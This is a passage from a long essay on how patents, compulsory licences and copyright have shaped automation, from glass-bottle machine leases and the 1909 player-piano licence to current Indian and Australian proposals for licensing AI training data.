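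The royalties also helped Owens's company, the largest manufacturer, against its competitors. The 1924 agreement let the company run forty feeders free of royalty, and it paid nothing on its own suction machines. Its smaller competitors paid Hartford for every bottle they made on a feeder, and part of that money went to Owens's company. One of the company's executives explained in 1922 that free use of both processes would let it win a price war and still make money.

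Expired patents let some manufacturers avoid Hartford's licences. The Kerr company used an older kind of feeder whose patents had run out, and it made 21.5 percent of the country's fruit jars without a Hartford licence. The original Owens patents on suction machines had also expired by 1930, but Hartford wrote in a memo that year that nobody "dare use" the current model, because newer patents covered its improvements. Owens's company refused to license the machine to anyone new after 1924, while using it for more than 80 percent of its own production.

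The Supreme Court agreed that the companies had broken antitrust law by combining their patents to divide up the market and keep prices high, but it rejected the trial judge's order that they license their existing patents free of charge. It allowed them to charge uniform royalties and required a court's approval for any restrictive condition in a lease. The justices also said that a patent owner acting alone need not use an invention or license it to anyone.

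The ruling's effect on automation is hard to measure. Government investigators began examining the industry in 1938, and the companies removed most of the restrictions from their licences before the trial judge ruled in 1942. By then the country was at war, so later output is a poor guide to the effect of the leases.

### What the leases meant for hand glass-blowers

The leases gave hand blowers little lasting protection. The leases probably had the most effect between 1904 and 1917, when few firms could get an Owens machine and the feeder was not yet on the market. Blowers at unlicensed firms kept their jobs longer than they would have if every factory could have bought the machine. But their employers were competing with machine-made bottles, so some blowers probably lost their jobs when their factory closed instead of when it automated.

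The feeder removed much of this protection, since it suited the smaller and more varied orders that the Owens machine handled badly. By the 1930s machines made nearly all American glass containers. A trade association official testified that the industry had run at 50 or 60 percent of capacity until 1936. Another feeder by then would mostly have taken work from an existing one, so Hartford's refusals protected the owners of other machines. The court case was about competition, so the judges did not need to work out how many blowers had lost their jobs or when.

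In 1926, when Hartford was trying to convince the Patent Office that its feeder had been a great success, Hartford's staff wrote an article about how organised labour had received automatic machinery. William Clarke, president of the American Flint Glass Workers' Union, signed it as his own work. Hartford paid him $8,000 in cash, and Owens's company covered part of the cost. Hartford later used the article in its lawsuit against Hazel-Atlas and won, but in 1944 the Supreme Court threw out the judgment because of the fraud.

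### Whether the owners meant to slow automation

Boulton and Watt earned more when mines saved more coal, so they had no reason to want fewer steam engines in general. They did want to stop engines that competed with theirs or used the condenser without payment. Arkwright's interests were more mixed because he sold licences but also ran mills, and each new mill competed with his own. He seems mainly to have wanted payment for the machines and to sell more yarn than his rivals.

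The glass companies went further and deliberately limited the number of machines. In 1932 Hartford's F. Goodwin Smith wrote to Ball Brothers, the largest maker of fruit jars, that the easiest course would be to license Kerr, Brockway and several other firms and collect royalties. Hartford was turning this business away because it preferred an arrangement with Ball Brothers, and Smith thought it a pity to upset a trade that was making reasonable profits. In 1933 another Hartford official listed the reasons for a deal to control forming machines, the first being to "prevent extra capacity being put into the glass industry".

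The companies aimed to keep the price of glass high, and the letters and memos Kloeb quotes show no sign that they cared about keeping hand workers in their jobs. Hartford explained in a 1928 memo that if it supplied feeders to everyone, manufacturers would use up the savings in price wars. Bottle buyers would have gained from those price wars. Kloeb concluded that Hartford wanted the greatest possible royalties, that Owens's company wanted high and stable prices, and that limiting the machines served both.

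The companies also tried to limit future machines. A 1930 Hartford memo listed three main purposes for taking out patents: to stop others copying Hartford's machines, to block different machines that could do the same job, and to "fence in" competing machines so that nobody could improve them. Of the 223 applications that Hartford filed from 1927 to 1929, the memo classed 88 as direct protection for its own devices and 112 as indirect protection, meant to block substitutes. The Supreme Court accepted the trial court's finding that the companies had discouraged the invention of glass-making machinery.

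## What statistical studies show about patents and the direction of invention

The glass companies' memos show what a few patent owners wanted, but those owners may have been unusual. Economists have looked for more general effects by comparing thousands of inventions. This is difficult because a promising invention is more likely both to be patented and to attract people who want to improve it, so patents could seem to encourage later work even if they hinder it. The better studies rely on natural experiments, in which a change in law or circumstance affects some inventions or firms and not others.

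### Countries without patent laws

In the mid-nineteenth century most European governments granted patents, but Switzerland did not and Denmark offered only rudimentary protection. The Netherlands abolished its patent system in 1869. Patent records can't show what people invented in these countries, so the economic historian Moser (2003), in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, used the catalogues of two world's fairs, held in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876. Committees in each country chose exhibits for their novelty and usefulness, and exhibitors did not need a patent. Moser's main comparison covers about 18,000 exhibits from northern Europe.

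Countries without patent laws did not clearly invent less, but they invented different things. Switzerland and Denmark had no patent laws when they exhibited at the 1851 world's fair in London. Switzerland sent 110 exhibits per million inhabitants, second only to Belgium among the visiting countries, and Denmark sent 37, the median. About a quarter of Swiss and Danish exhibits were scientific instruments, a class that included watches. Bavaria had the next highest share, at 14 percent, and Britain's was 8 percent.

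Moser explains this as a choice between patents and secrecy. A patent expires and requires the inventor to publish the invention, while a secret lasts until somebody works it out. A secret with a one in ten chance of leaking each year lasts ten years on average, so a 14-year patent is better. If the chance is one in twenty, the secret lasts twenty years on average, and secrecy is better. Without patents, inventors do best in fields where inventions are easy to keep secret. Swiss watchmakers let nobody into their workrooms, and twelve German experts failed to reconstruct one Swiss inventor's watch springs. A machine for sale is much easier to take apart and copy. Among British exhibits in 1851, almost 39 percent of manufacturing machines were patented, compared with less than 10 percent of scientific instruments and foods.

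Machines also made up a smaller share of the exhibits from countries without patents, especially machines for factories and farms. Moser suggests that these countries may have mechanised more slowly, but the evidence is weaker. The gap in machinery was smaller than the gap in instruments once she allowed for population and income. Secrecy may explain some of the machinery gap. One Danish firm, for example, exhibited paper glazed by its own machine but kept the machine at home. Swiss and Dutch firms could also copy foreign machines without paying for a licence, so they may have used many machines while inventing few.

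The comparison also rests on only 22 country observations, and all the countries without patents were small. The Dutch case comes closest to a natural experiment. Food processing rose from 11 percent of Dutch exhibits in 1851 to between 33 and 37 percent in 1876 (Moser gives more than one figure), after the Netherlands had abolished patents. But food also rose from about 4 percent to nearly 16 percent of exhibits in countries that kept patents, so abolition explains only part of the Dutch change.

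Later studies also used exhibition data. Moser (2012) studied more than 8,000 British and American exhibits from 1851 to 1915 and found that 89 percent of the British exhibits in 1851 had no patent, so most invention at the time took place outside the patent system. Donges and Selgert (2022) found that world's fair exhibits increased in German regions that adopted Prussia's patent law. Unlike Moser's comparison, theirs suggests that patent rules can change the amount of invention as well as its direction. But they credit the increase to more competition and a freer spread of knowledge, which is not the usual argument for stronger patents.

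### When judges strike down a patent

Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, studied what happens when a court invalidates a patent. They used a natural experiment at the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country. A computer assigns three judges to each case at random, and the majority decides. Judges differ widely in how often they vote to invalidate patents, from 24 to 76 percent of cases.

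If the three judges vote against patents at rates f₁, f₂ and f₃, the chance that at least two of them will do so in a given case is

f₁f₂f₃ + f₁f₂(1 − f₃) + f₁(1 − f₂)f₃ + (1 − f₁)f₂f₃

Three judges who each vote to invalidate 30 percent of patents would strike down about 22 percent by majority vote, and three who each vote to invalidate 60 percent would strike down about 65 percent. A patent's survival therefore depends partly on the chance assignment of judges, which is unrelated to how promising the invention is. Galasso and Schankerman used this chance variation to isolate the effect of losing a patent.

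"Patents and Cumulative Innovation: Causal Evidence from the Courts" (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) examines 1,357 decisions on patent validity by the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit from 1983 to 2008. It counts how often other firms' patents cited each disputed patent over the next five years. Applicants must cite relevant earlier patents even if a court has invalidated them, so the count remains usable after a patent is invalidated. Citations rose by about 50 percent on average when the court invalidated a patent. The rise began only after two years, about when new projects would start to produce applications, so publicity from the court case is an unlikely cause.

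The effect differed greatly between fields. Invalidation raised citations by an estimated 320 percent in medical instruments and biotechnology, 203 percent in electronics and 178 percent in computers and communications. These figures come from a model that groups fields by how complex their products are and how many firms own the patents. When Galasso and Schankerman analysed each field alone, they no longer found an effect in electronics. They found no statistically significant effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical inventions.

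"Patents and Cumulative Innovation" attributes the blocking of later inventions to failed licence negotiations. A patent owner often can't tell how much a newcomer's improvement is worth and may set too high a fee for a modest one. Products in computing and electronics may also need licences from many owners, which gives negotiations more chances to fail. The increase in citations after patents were invalidated came entirely from small firms building on inventions whose patents large firms had lost. Citations of large firms' patents by small firms rose by about 520 percent.

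Most industrial machines fall in the mechanical field, so this evidence suggests that patents do little to slow improvements to them, though it can't rule out a moderate effect. Citations to mechanical inventions rose by an estimated 19 percent or so, with a margin of error running from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of nearly 90 percent. A single patent may also have less effect than a pool of 800, such as the one the glass companies built.

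Only about one in 2,000 patents granted between 1980 and 1999 had its validity appealed to the Federal Circuit, and these tended to be the valuable ones. Citations are also an imperfect measure of new products. Galasso and Schankerman checked them against requests to the US Food and Drug Administration for approval of medical devices, and against clinical trials of drugs, and found the same pattern, with a clear effect for devices and none for drugs. Their method can't show whether firms would have made the original inventions without the prospect of a patent, because every patent in the study had already been granted when the judges ruled.

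### Gene patents

Human genes are another place to look for blocking, because a researcher who wants to study a particular gene can't easily switch to another. Galasso and Schankerman cite two earlier studies in which property rights seemed to cut follow-on genetic and biomedical research by about 20 to 40 percent. One, by the economist Heidi Williams, examined genes that the company Celera had sequenced.

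Williams later reached a different result for patents. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later scientific research and commercial investment. They compared genes in accepted applications with genes in rejected ones, rather than with all other genes, because patented genes already looked more valuable before anyone patented them. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, much as Galasso and Schankerman used judges. Both methods indicated that, on average, gene patents had no important effect on follow-on work.

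This result can be reconciled with the court study. Sampat and Williams averaged over a large number of gene patents, and many owners may never have enforced theirs. The court cases involved patents that someone thought worth an expensive fight, and even there a small group accounted for most of the increase. Celera had also controlled its genes through contracts that restricted access to its data, and such contracts may hinder research more than a patent on a published sequence does.

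### Wages and automation patents

None of these studies separates machines that replace workers from other inventions. *Induced Automation Innovation* (Hemous, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) does, by identifying automation patents among machinery patents. The classification seems valid, since US sectors with more of this automation saw larger declines in routine tasks.

Hémous and colleagues asked whether firms that invent machines respond to the wages their customers pay. They combined data on wages in 41 countries with data on where each firm did business. Higher wages for low-skilled workers led to more automation patents but not to more patents on other machinery. In an earlier version of the paper, Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024) estimated an elasticity of 2 to 5, meaning that a 10 percent rise in these wages leads to roughly 20 to 50 percent more automation patents. In a still earlier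 version, Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues (2022) reported that the Hartz reforms, which loosened Germany's labour market in the early 2000s, had a negative effect on automation innovation.

Wages seem to affect invention in machinery more than patents do, since Galasso and Schankerman found no clear change in that field after courts invalidated patents. The comparison is imperfect because their study counts citations of a single disputed patent, while the wage study counts all the automation patents a firm takes out. A rise in wages can also affect every machine maker that sells in a country, whereas a court decision affects only the firms that want to build on one invention.

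Under the adoption rule, a wage rise can offset a royalty. In the earlier example, the machine saved $4 on a task that cost $10 in labour. A 10 percent wage rise adds $1 to that saving, which helps the buyer as much as removing a $1 royalty. If the owner took a third of the original saving, as Boulton and Watt did, the royalty would be $1.33, and a wage rise of about 13 percent would offset it. Ordinary wage changes over a few years can therefore matter to a buyer as much as a heavy royalty, though they do not help a buyer whom the owner refuses to license.

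Hemous and colleagues did not compare different patent laws, so they can't say how many of the patented machines inventors would have made without patents. They also miss machines that firms kept secret. According to the University of Zurich's press release on the study, *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, the researchers want more work on whether rising wages for high-skilled workers encourage AI development.

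### Patents on software and AI in the United States

An AI developer can get a US patent only if the invention is of a kind eligible for one. Section 101 of the Patent Act covers new and useful processes and machines, but courts exclude abstract ideas. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court considered patents on using a computer as a go-between in financial trades, to reduce the risk that one side would fail to pay. The Court held that a judge should ask whether a patent claims an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds an inventive concept, which requires more than carrying out the idea on an ordinary computer.

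This matters for automation because many software inventions get a computer to do something people already did. After *Alice*, an inventor generally can't patent that step alone. As in early modern England, refusing the patent leaves everyone free to automate the task.

The Federal Circuit applied the same reasoning to machine learning in *Recentive v. Fox* (2025). Recentive had patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and choose which programmes television stations should broadcast. The judges held that applying established machine-learning methods to a new kind of data does not qualify for a patent, even if it does the job faster than people.

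In *Adjusting to Alice* (2020), economists at the US Patent Office measured how the *Alice* ruling affected patent applications. In the eighteen months after the ruling, the chance that an examiner's first response would reject an application as ineligible rose by 31 percent in the affected technologies. New guidance to examiners in 2019 reduced that chance by 25 percent within a year.

In *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition* (2022), Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues studied firms whose patents the ruling had weakened. These firms patented less afterwards. The large ones gained sales and market value and faced fewer lawsuits. The small ones faced more competition and lost profits and value, although they spent more on research. They also had more employees sign non-disclosure agreements, which fits Moser's idea that inventors turn to secrecy when patents protect them poorly.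 Galasso and Schankerman found that small firms gain when a large firm loses a patent, so the effect of weaker patents on a small firm seems to depend on whether it mainly owns patents or needs to use other people's.

The Patent Office became more open to AI patents in September 2025, when a panel reversed an earlier rejection in *Ex parte Desjardins*, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Post-Grant Patent Updates* (2026). The application covered a way of training a model on a second task without losing performance on the first, by identifying which parameters mattered most. The panel held that such a method can be eligible for a patent if it improves how the model works. Morrison Foerster's *USPTO Director Signals Support for AI Patent Eligibility* adds that the panel warned examiners against treating all machine learning as an unpatentable algorithm. The applicants still did not get their patent,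 because the panel left in place a separate rejection for obviousness.

The Office made the decision a binding precedent for its own staff in November 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the Office was treating AI inventions more favourably than it had in years. It is not always clear whether an invention is a better model or an ordinary model doing a new job. Fish & Richardson's *PTAB Reverses 101 Rejection Under Desjardins Framework* describes a later appeal in which the Office accepted claims for an AI-based business method because it found a technological improvement in the software.

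Courts don't have to follow the Patent Office, and in 2026 the Federal Circuit continued to reject some software patents. It ruled against claims for calculating profitability in September (Esfandiari 2026, *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible*) and against claims for digital advertising technology in October (McDermott 2026, *CAFC Affirms Win for Hulu*). In July, however, it partly revived a patent case against Amazon over digital picture frames (Esfandiari 2026, *CAFC Partially Reverses Ineligibility Ruling on Digital Picture Frame Patents*). On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Federal Circuit's approach to computer-related inventions (Brachmann 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*).

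Congress could change the rule by passing the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which would widen what inventors can patent. In *The Supreme Court Broke Patent Eligibility*, Osenga (2026) urged lawmakers to act while a Senate committee was preparing to examine the bill in July. Law360's *Patent Eligibility Bill Divides Senators Over Health Costs* reports that several senators strongly supported such a bill at a hearing, while others worried about its effect on healthcare costs.

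### Eligibility and investment in AI

Neither study of *Alice* measures investment in AI, so any effect of the eligibility rules on it remains a guess. Spending on AI grew enormously in the decade after the ruling, so the boom did not require easy patents, but firms might have spent more or less under a different rule. Comparing spending before and after *Desjardins* would not help much, because the decision is recent and other things also affected AI companies in 2026.

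Patents may have little effect on the training of large models. Barnes & Thornburg asks in *New Eyes on AI* how a patent owner could detect a rival's use of a patented training method when the training happens in private. Because such use is hard to detect, patents on training methods are less valuable and secrecy is more effective, as it was for the Swiss watchmakers. Developers can therefore profit from better training methods without patents.

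Patents may matter more for AI products that competitors can examine and copy, and for new firms that need to attract investors. Galasso and Schankerman note that a patent can help a small firm raise money. But they also found that large firms' patents held back small firms in computing, among other fields, so wider patent eligibility could make it harder for some small firms to build on existing software.

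## Compulsory licences and the machines that replaced musicians

Patent and copyright owners can usually refuse to sell a licence, as Owens's company did with its bottle machine. Under a compulsory licence, they must let anyone use the protected work at a price set by law or by a public body. Under the adoption rule given earlier, machines should spread faster than they would under an ordinary right, because no owner can turn a user away and nobody has to negotiate a price, but a little more slowly than they would with no right at all, because users still pay. In the earlier example, a law fixing the royalty at $0.50 a task would have let the small firm automate, while the owner's preferred $1.50 did not.

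The United States tried this with music in 1909, and governments are now considering similar schemes for training AI.

### Player pianos and the Aeolian contracts

A player piano plays itself from a roll of paper, striking a note for each punched hole. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1908 decision in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company*, Americans were using 70,000 to 75,000 of these instruments in 1902, and factories made between 1 and 1.5 million rolls that year. Roll makers could buy one copy of the sheet music, punch it into a roll and pay the composer nothing more.

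White-Smith, a music publisher, sued Apollo, which sold player pianos and rolls, over two songs. Another player-piano company, Aeolian, had agreed to fund the publishers' side, even though a ruling that rolls were copies would have applied to its own rolls too. Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018) explains that in 1902 Aeolian had signed exclusive contracts with many of the major publishers for the right to reproduce their music mechanically, if a court found that such a right existed. If the publishers won, Aeolian could use their songs, and they could not license them to its competitors.

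The Supreme Court ruled against the publishers. It held that a copy of a piece of music had to be a written or printed record that people could read, and people did not read piano rolls. The judges accepted that the roll makers were profiting from composers' work for free, but left the remedy to Congress.

Congress had begun working on a new copyright law before the decision. At hearings in June 1906, many of Aeolian's opponents argued that it was trying to monopolise the player piano through its music licences. Aeolian sent nobody, but had a young lawyer, Nathan Burkan, publish a pamphlet in which he denied the charge but admitted that the contracts existed.

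According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *The Compulsory License Provisions of the U.S. Copyright Law*, the 1909 Copyright Act was the first US law to recognise a right over mechanical reproduction, and Congress limited that right from the start with a compulsory licence. A composer could keep a song off rolls and records altogether. But once the composer had allowed one company to use it, any other company could do the same for two cents a copy, so Aeolian's contracts no longer excluded its competitors.

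The House committee wrote in its report that it wanted composers to get a fair return without creating oppressive monopolies. Congress therefore acted deliberately to keep the trade in these machines open to competitors. It showed much less interest in the pianists the machines replaced.

The two-cent compulsory licence covered only the song. In *Aeolian v. Royal Music* (1912), Royal had the right to make rolls of a song that Aeolian had already issued, but it copied Aeolian's roll instead of punching its own from the sheet music. The court ruled that the licence did not entitle Royal to use a competitor's labour by copying its roll.

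The two-cent royalty probably made very little difference to the spread of player pianos. On the 1902 figures, factories made at most about 21 rolls for each instrument in use, so the royalty would have come to about 43 cents a year on a machine that sold for around $250. By 1923 more than half the pianos made in the United States were player pianos. Radio and better phonographs then ruined the business within a few years. A composers' right without the compulsory licence might have had a larger effect, because Aeolian could have treated its rivals much as Hartford treated glass-makers who wanted a feeder.

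### The recording ban of 1942–44

The 1909 Act entitled composers to payment when machines used their songs, but it gave performers nothing. *A Circle and a “C”*, a history from the Association for Recorded Sound Collections, explains that American singers could not register a copyright in their recordings until at least 1972. State courts helped them inconsistently. Pennsylvania's highest court let the bandleader Fred Waring stop a radio station playing his records in 1937, but in 1940 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a similar claim over Paul Whiteman's records.

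By then recordings had already put many musicians out of work. After sound films arrived in 1927, cinemas dismissed most of the musicians they had employed to accompany silent films. The American Federation of Musicians, the main union, estimated that musicians lost about 22,000 theatre jobs within three years and gained a few hundred playing for soundtracks. The union paid for newspaper advertisements against "canned music", but cinemas did not bring the orchestras back. Many radio stations also filled their airtime with records.

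The union's president, James Petrillo, argued that musicians were in an unusual position because they made the thing that replaced them, unlike the iceman, who had not built the refrigerator. The musicians had no copyright to enforce and could only withhold their labour, so union members stopped making records on 1 August 1942. Petrillo demanded that the companies pay a royalty on each record into a fund for unemployed musicians.

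The companies held out by releasing recordings they had stockpiled before the ban and reissuing old ones. Most singers did not belong to the union, so Columbia recorded Frank Sinatra with a choir in place of a band. Decca gave in after about a year, in September 1943. RCA Victor and Columbia signed in November 1944, after Petrillo had refused both an order from the National War Labor Board and a personal request from President Roosevelt.

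The royalty started at a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record, or about 0.7 percent of the price. The fund hired union members to give free public concerts, so a former cinema violinist who had never made a record could get some of the money. But in 1947 the Taft–Hartley Act stopped employers from paying into funds that a union alone controlled. The musicians struck again for most of 1948, and the companies agreed to pay an independent trustee instead.

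### Did paying musicians slow down recording?

The royalty almost certainly did not slow recording. US record sales were worth about $109 million in 1945 and about $218 million in 1946, the first two full years in which all the big companies paid. The end of the war explains much of that jump, but a charge of less than one percent could hardly have held sales back. The royalty also came too late to affect the cinemas' conversion to sound, which had happened more than ten years earlier.

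The ban kept most new band music off the major labels for two years. Its effect on total sales is hard to separate from the war's, because the government had cut the supply of shellac, the main material for records, a few months before the ban began. The ban may have had more influence on what companies recorded. Singers became more prominent in these years and the big bands declined afterwards, although historians disagree about how much of this the ban caused.

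The payments also provided little compensation. The fund took in a few million dollars before 1948 and the union had more than 200,000 members, so an equal split would have given each member perhaps $20. Some of the musicians who made the records resented the fund. In the mid-1950s Petrillo diverted a pay rise for recording musicians into it, and in 1958 many Los Angeles studio players left for a rival union. They disagreed with Petrillo's view that the money belonged to musicians displaced by records rather than those who played on them.

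In Britain, record companies' power to refuse permission kept musicians in work for decades. After a court decision in 1934, the companies had a right over the public playing of their records. With the Musicians' Union's support, they used it to limit how many hours of records the BBC could broadcast, a limit known as needletime. The BBC had to fill much of the remaining time with live musicians, even on its pop station, Radio 1, which opened in 1967. In 1988 the competition authority recommended ending the limits, and in 1990 Parliament replaced them with a compulsory licence, which let broadcasters play as many records as they wanted as long as they continued to pay.

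### The Rome Convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets international standards on work, treated recorded music as an employment problem. Musicians' unions had brought the issue to the ILO in the 1920s. The ILO planned to discuss performers' rights at its 1940 conference, but the war prevented this. In the 1950s it resumed the work with UNESCO and the office that ran the main copyright treaty, the Berne Convention, and this led to the Rome Convention of 1961.

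The convention lets performers prevent others from recording or broadcasting a live performance without their consent. Once a record is on sale, a radio station may play it without asking but owes a single fair payment. Each country can direct that payment to the performers, the record company or both, and can also opt out of requiring this payment. Performers who agree to appear in a film lose most of these protections for that film.

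The ILO had begun with musicians who had lost their jobs, but the convention provides payment for musicians who have made records. A band that a café replaces with a jukebox gets no help from it unless the band is also on the records. The United States never joined, and American radio stations went on playing records without paying the performers.

### India's mandatory licence for AI training

A compulsory licence for AI training would let developers copy protected works without permission but require them to pay. A committee set up by India's commerce ministry proposed the most complete plan of this kind in a December 2025 working paper. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and no owner could refuse. They would owe nothing until they earned money from a model, and would then pay a percentage of its worldwide revenue. A government-appointed committee would set the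 rate, and a single non-profit body would collect the money and share it among owners who had registered their works.

The plan has stalled. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee had not produced its second working paper, which the government had promised by February. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of film, music, publishing and news groups, says India has not moved forward with the licence because the US government, creative industries and technology companies opposed it.

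The Delhi High Court has meanwhile eased some of the pressure on developers. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports that in the news agency ANI's suit against OpenAI, the court differed with the working paper and held that building language models would become uneconomic if developers needed licences from many sources. A single compulsory licence would largely meet that objection. But if developers need no licence at all, the government's scheme would add a charge without removing an obstacle. The order is only interim, as Hindustan Times' *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026) stresses, so a final judgment could still require licences.

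### The Australian dispute

In October 2025 Australia's attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a text and data mining exception that would have let developers train on Australian works for free (*Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*). Her department then asked for views on three options, which were to leave licensing voluntary, create a compulsory licence, or create an extended collective licence, according to the technology industry association AIIA (2025).

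Under an extended collective licence, a body that represents many owners agrees terms with users, and the law applies those terms to similar owners who never joined. Owners can usually opt out. Nordic countries have used the method since the early 1960s, at first for broadcasting. Spain's culture ministry drafted a decree on such licences for AI in 2024 and withdrew it within months after creators objected.

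In September 2026 Senator David Pocock tabled leaked government proposals titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options. In one, an AI company that had made deals with enough right holders could train on any other Australian material that its owner had not digitally protected. In the other, companies would make deals with collecting societies, which would also cover creators in the same industry who were not members. By November, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026), the government was proposing either payments into a central fund for creators or a minimum number of deals.

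These differ from the 1909 licence in that owners could opt out and no public body would set a price for each work. They share its main feature, that a company may use a work before its owner has agreed. The table compares them with the Indian plan, the 1909 law and a private proposal discussed below.

| Scheme | Can an owner refuse? | Who sets the price? | Who is paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1909 | Only until the first recording | Congress | The song's owner |
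| India's plan | No | A government-appointed committee | Owners who register |
| Australia, collecting societies | Yes, by protecting the work | Societies and AI companies | Members, and others in the same industry |
| Australia, minimum number of deals | Yes, by protecting the work | The parties to each deal | Owners who get a deal |
| Training permit and separate fund | Yes, by opting out | The government | Creators who meet the fund's rules |

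On 24 November, Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reported that a parliamentary inquiry had backed finding a new way to pay artists for AI training, with support from the governing party and the main opposition. The music industry still opposed any change. The performing rights body APRA had just started a campaign, "Not theirs to take". According to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026), the Australian Society of Authors and *The Guardian* also support the campaign.

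### Who sets the price

Right holders expect a price set by the state to be too low. In IMPF's *International and Australian Rightsholder Letter to Prime Minister* (2026), music publishers and others argue that sorting works into broad classes by value would be arbitrary, and that licensing markets are already emerging without help. The history of the two-cent rate supports the concern about low prices. Congress left the rate unchanged until 1978, when consumer prices were about six times their 1913 level. The rate also acted as a ceiling, because no record company would agree to pay more for a song it could use for two cents.

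A royalty set as a percentage of revenue, as in the Indian plan, would at least rise with inflation. The rate would still be a guess, since nobody knows what a free market would charge for the right to train on everything. The deals that some publishers have signed with AI companies are a poor guide, because they often include paywalled material or a steady supply of new articles. Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, also wanted to wait. It told the government that the licensing market was still developing and that legislating early could displace deals already being made. India's technology companies and the world's publishers seem to agree on little else, and they probably hope for very different market prices.

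Rod Sims, who used to run Australia's competition regulator, wants AI companies to negotiate or go to court. His earlier scheme, the News Media Bargaining Code, made Google and Meta pay Australian media companies $1 billion. Sims points out that the supermarkets Coles and Woolworths regularly deal with far more suppliers than AI companies would need to. The comparison works for large publishers and record labels, but less well for a model trained on text from across the web, because the developer often can't identify the authors, whereas a supermarket knows its suppliers.

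### Who gets the money

In 1909 royalties were easy to work out, because each piano roll contained one song and the maker could count the rolls. A language model is trained on a very large number of works, and nobody can say how much of its revenue is due to any one of them. Any scheme for paying rights holders therefore has to use a substitute measure, such as registration, sales or membership of a collecting society.

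The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026), by the head of the non-profit Good Ancestors, proposes to stop trying to match payments to works. AI companies would buy a training permit from the government, and a separate fund would pay creators, much as Australia already compensates authors whose books are in public libraries. This avoids arguments about what is in a dataset. But the permit fee would go into general government revenue, so later governments could cut the fund without lowering the fee.

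The size of the fund matters more than the formula. If it had A$100 million a year and a million people qualified, equal shares would be A$100 each. Paying only professional artists would make the shares larger, but would leave out many people whose writing was also used to train the models.

*AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reports that the AI companies have offered yearly payments into a creators' fund in return for an exemption. In its *Open letter*, the recorded-music industry body ARIA objects that a technology company could shut such a fund down once it was no longer useful. A statutory duty to pay would answer that objection. Petrillo's fund rested on a contract and lasted about three years before a change in the law forced him to start again.

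Smaller owners may have the most to gain from a collective scheme. Screenrights (2025), which collects royalties for film and television makers, supports an extended collective licence because it would give smaller copyright holders better access to licensing. Collecting societies have their own interest in recommending such a licence, since it would give them more members and more money to administer.

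The Digital Creators Coalition argues that a fund only for Australians would breach Australia's trade agreement with the United States, which requires equal treatment. Sims has said that overseas owners might bring a constitutional challenge, arguing that the government was acquiring their property without the "just terms" the constitution guarantees. If the fund did pay foreigners, most of the money would presumably go abroad, and Australian musicians would receive less than either side's campaign suggests.

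### Consent

Many creators care more about permission than about price. In October, News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' group, and other bodies told Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, that the proposals "flip the default" by letting AI companies take material without permission. They consider registries burdensome and robots.txt, a file that tells web crawlers which pages to avoid, unworkable. Albanese had said in July that artists should control the use of their work, including its price. An opt-out gives them some control over use, but a price set by somebody else is hard to reconcile with his statement.

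Supporters answer that an opt-out gives owners more control than it seems to. Thomson Geer, a law firm, notes that owners who leave an extended licence can negotiate for themselves without a compulsory price weakening their position. The 1909 law gave composers less control, since a composer who had licensed one company could not refuse the next. But if many owners opt out, the licence covers less and is worth less to developers.

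The Berne Convention expressly lets countries limit a composer's right over recordings, provided that the composer gets fair payment. It has no similar clause for AI training, so a government would have to justify a compulsory licence for training under the general limits on exceptions. The Digital Creators Coalition thinks Australia's proposals would exceed those limits. The proposals should be easier to defend than India's plan, because owners could opt out.

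The Strategist's article answers the consent objection by arguing that if AI companies train in the United States or Japan instead, Australian creators will get little or nothing there and have no way to opt out. Sims disputes the premise, saying that AI companies want from Australia "what they cannot get in the USA or elsewhere". If American courts require licences for training, a creator who accepted the Australian scheme would have given up a real right to refuse, but if they rule that training is fair use, the fund may be the only payment available.

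## Copyright claims over the works used to train AI

A licensing scheme for AI training matters less if developers can train on protected works without permission. Courts in the United States and the EU are still deciding whether they can. The American case that has gone furthest involved Ross Intelligence, a small company whose software did part of lawyers' research.

### Where the copying happens

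During training, a language model learns to write by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in passages from a stored collection of text. A computer compares each prediction with the original and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. After enough repetitions, the predictions become good.

The developer first has to obtain the text by scraping websites, buying books or downloading files from pirate libraries, which puts a full copy of each work on its computers. Engineers make more copies when they clean and sort the files, and the training computers copy each passage into memory. The model still works if the developer deletes the collection after training, but it may have memorised some passages, especially ones that appeared many times in the collection. When people use the model, it may write something close to a protected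 work, either because it memorised the text or because the product has just looked up a web page.

Copyright applies to each act of copying, so a developer can win on one and lose on another.

| Stage | What the developer copies | What a judge has to decide | What a losing developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring works | Whole works, onto its own computers | Whether it got them lawfully | Pay damages, then buy or license its copies |
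| Training | Passages, into memory, many times over | Whether fair use or another exception covers training | Get licences or train without the works |
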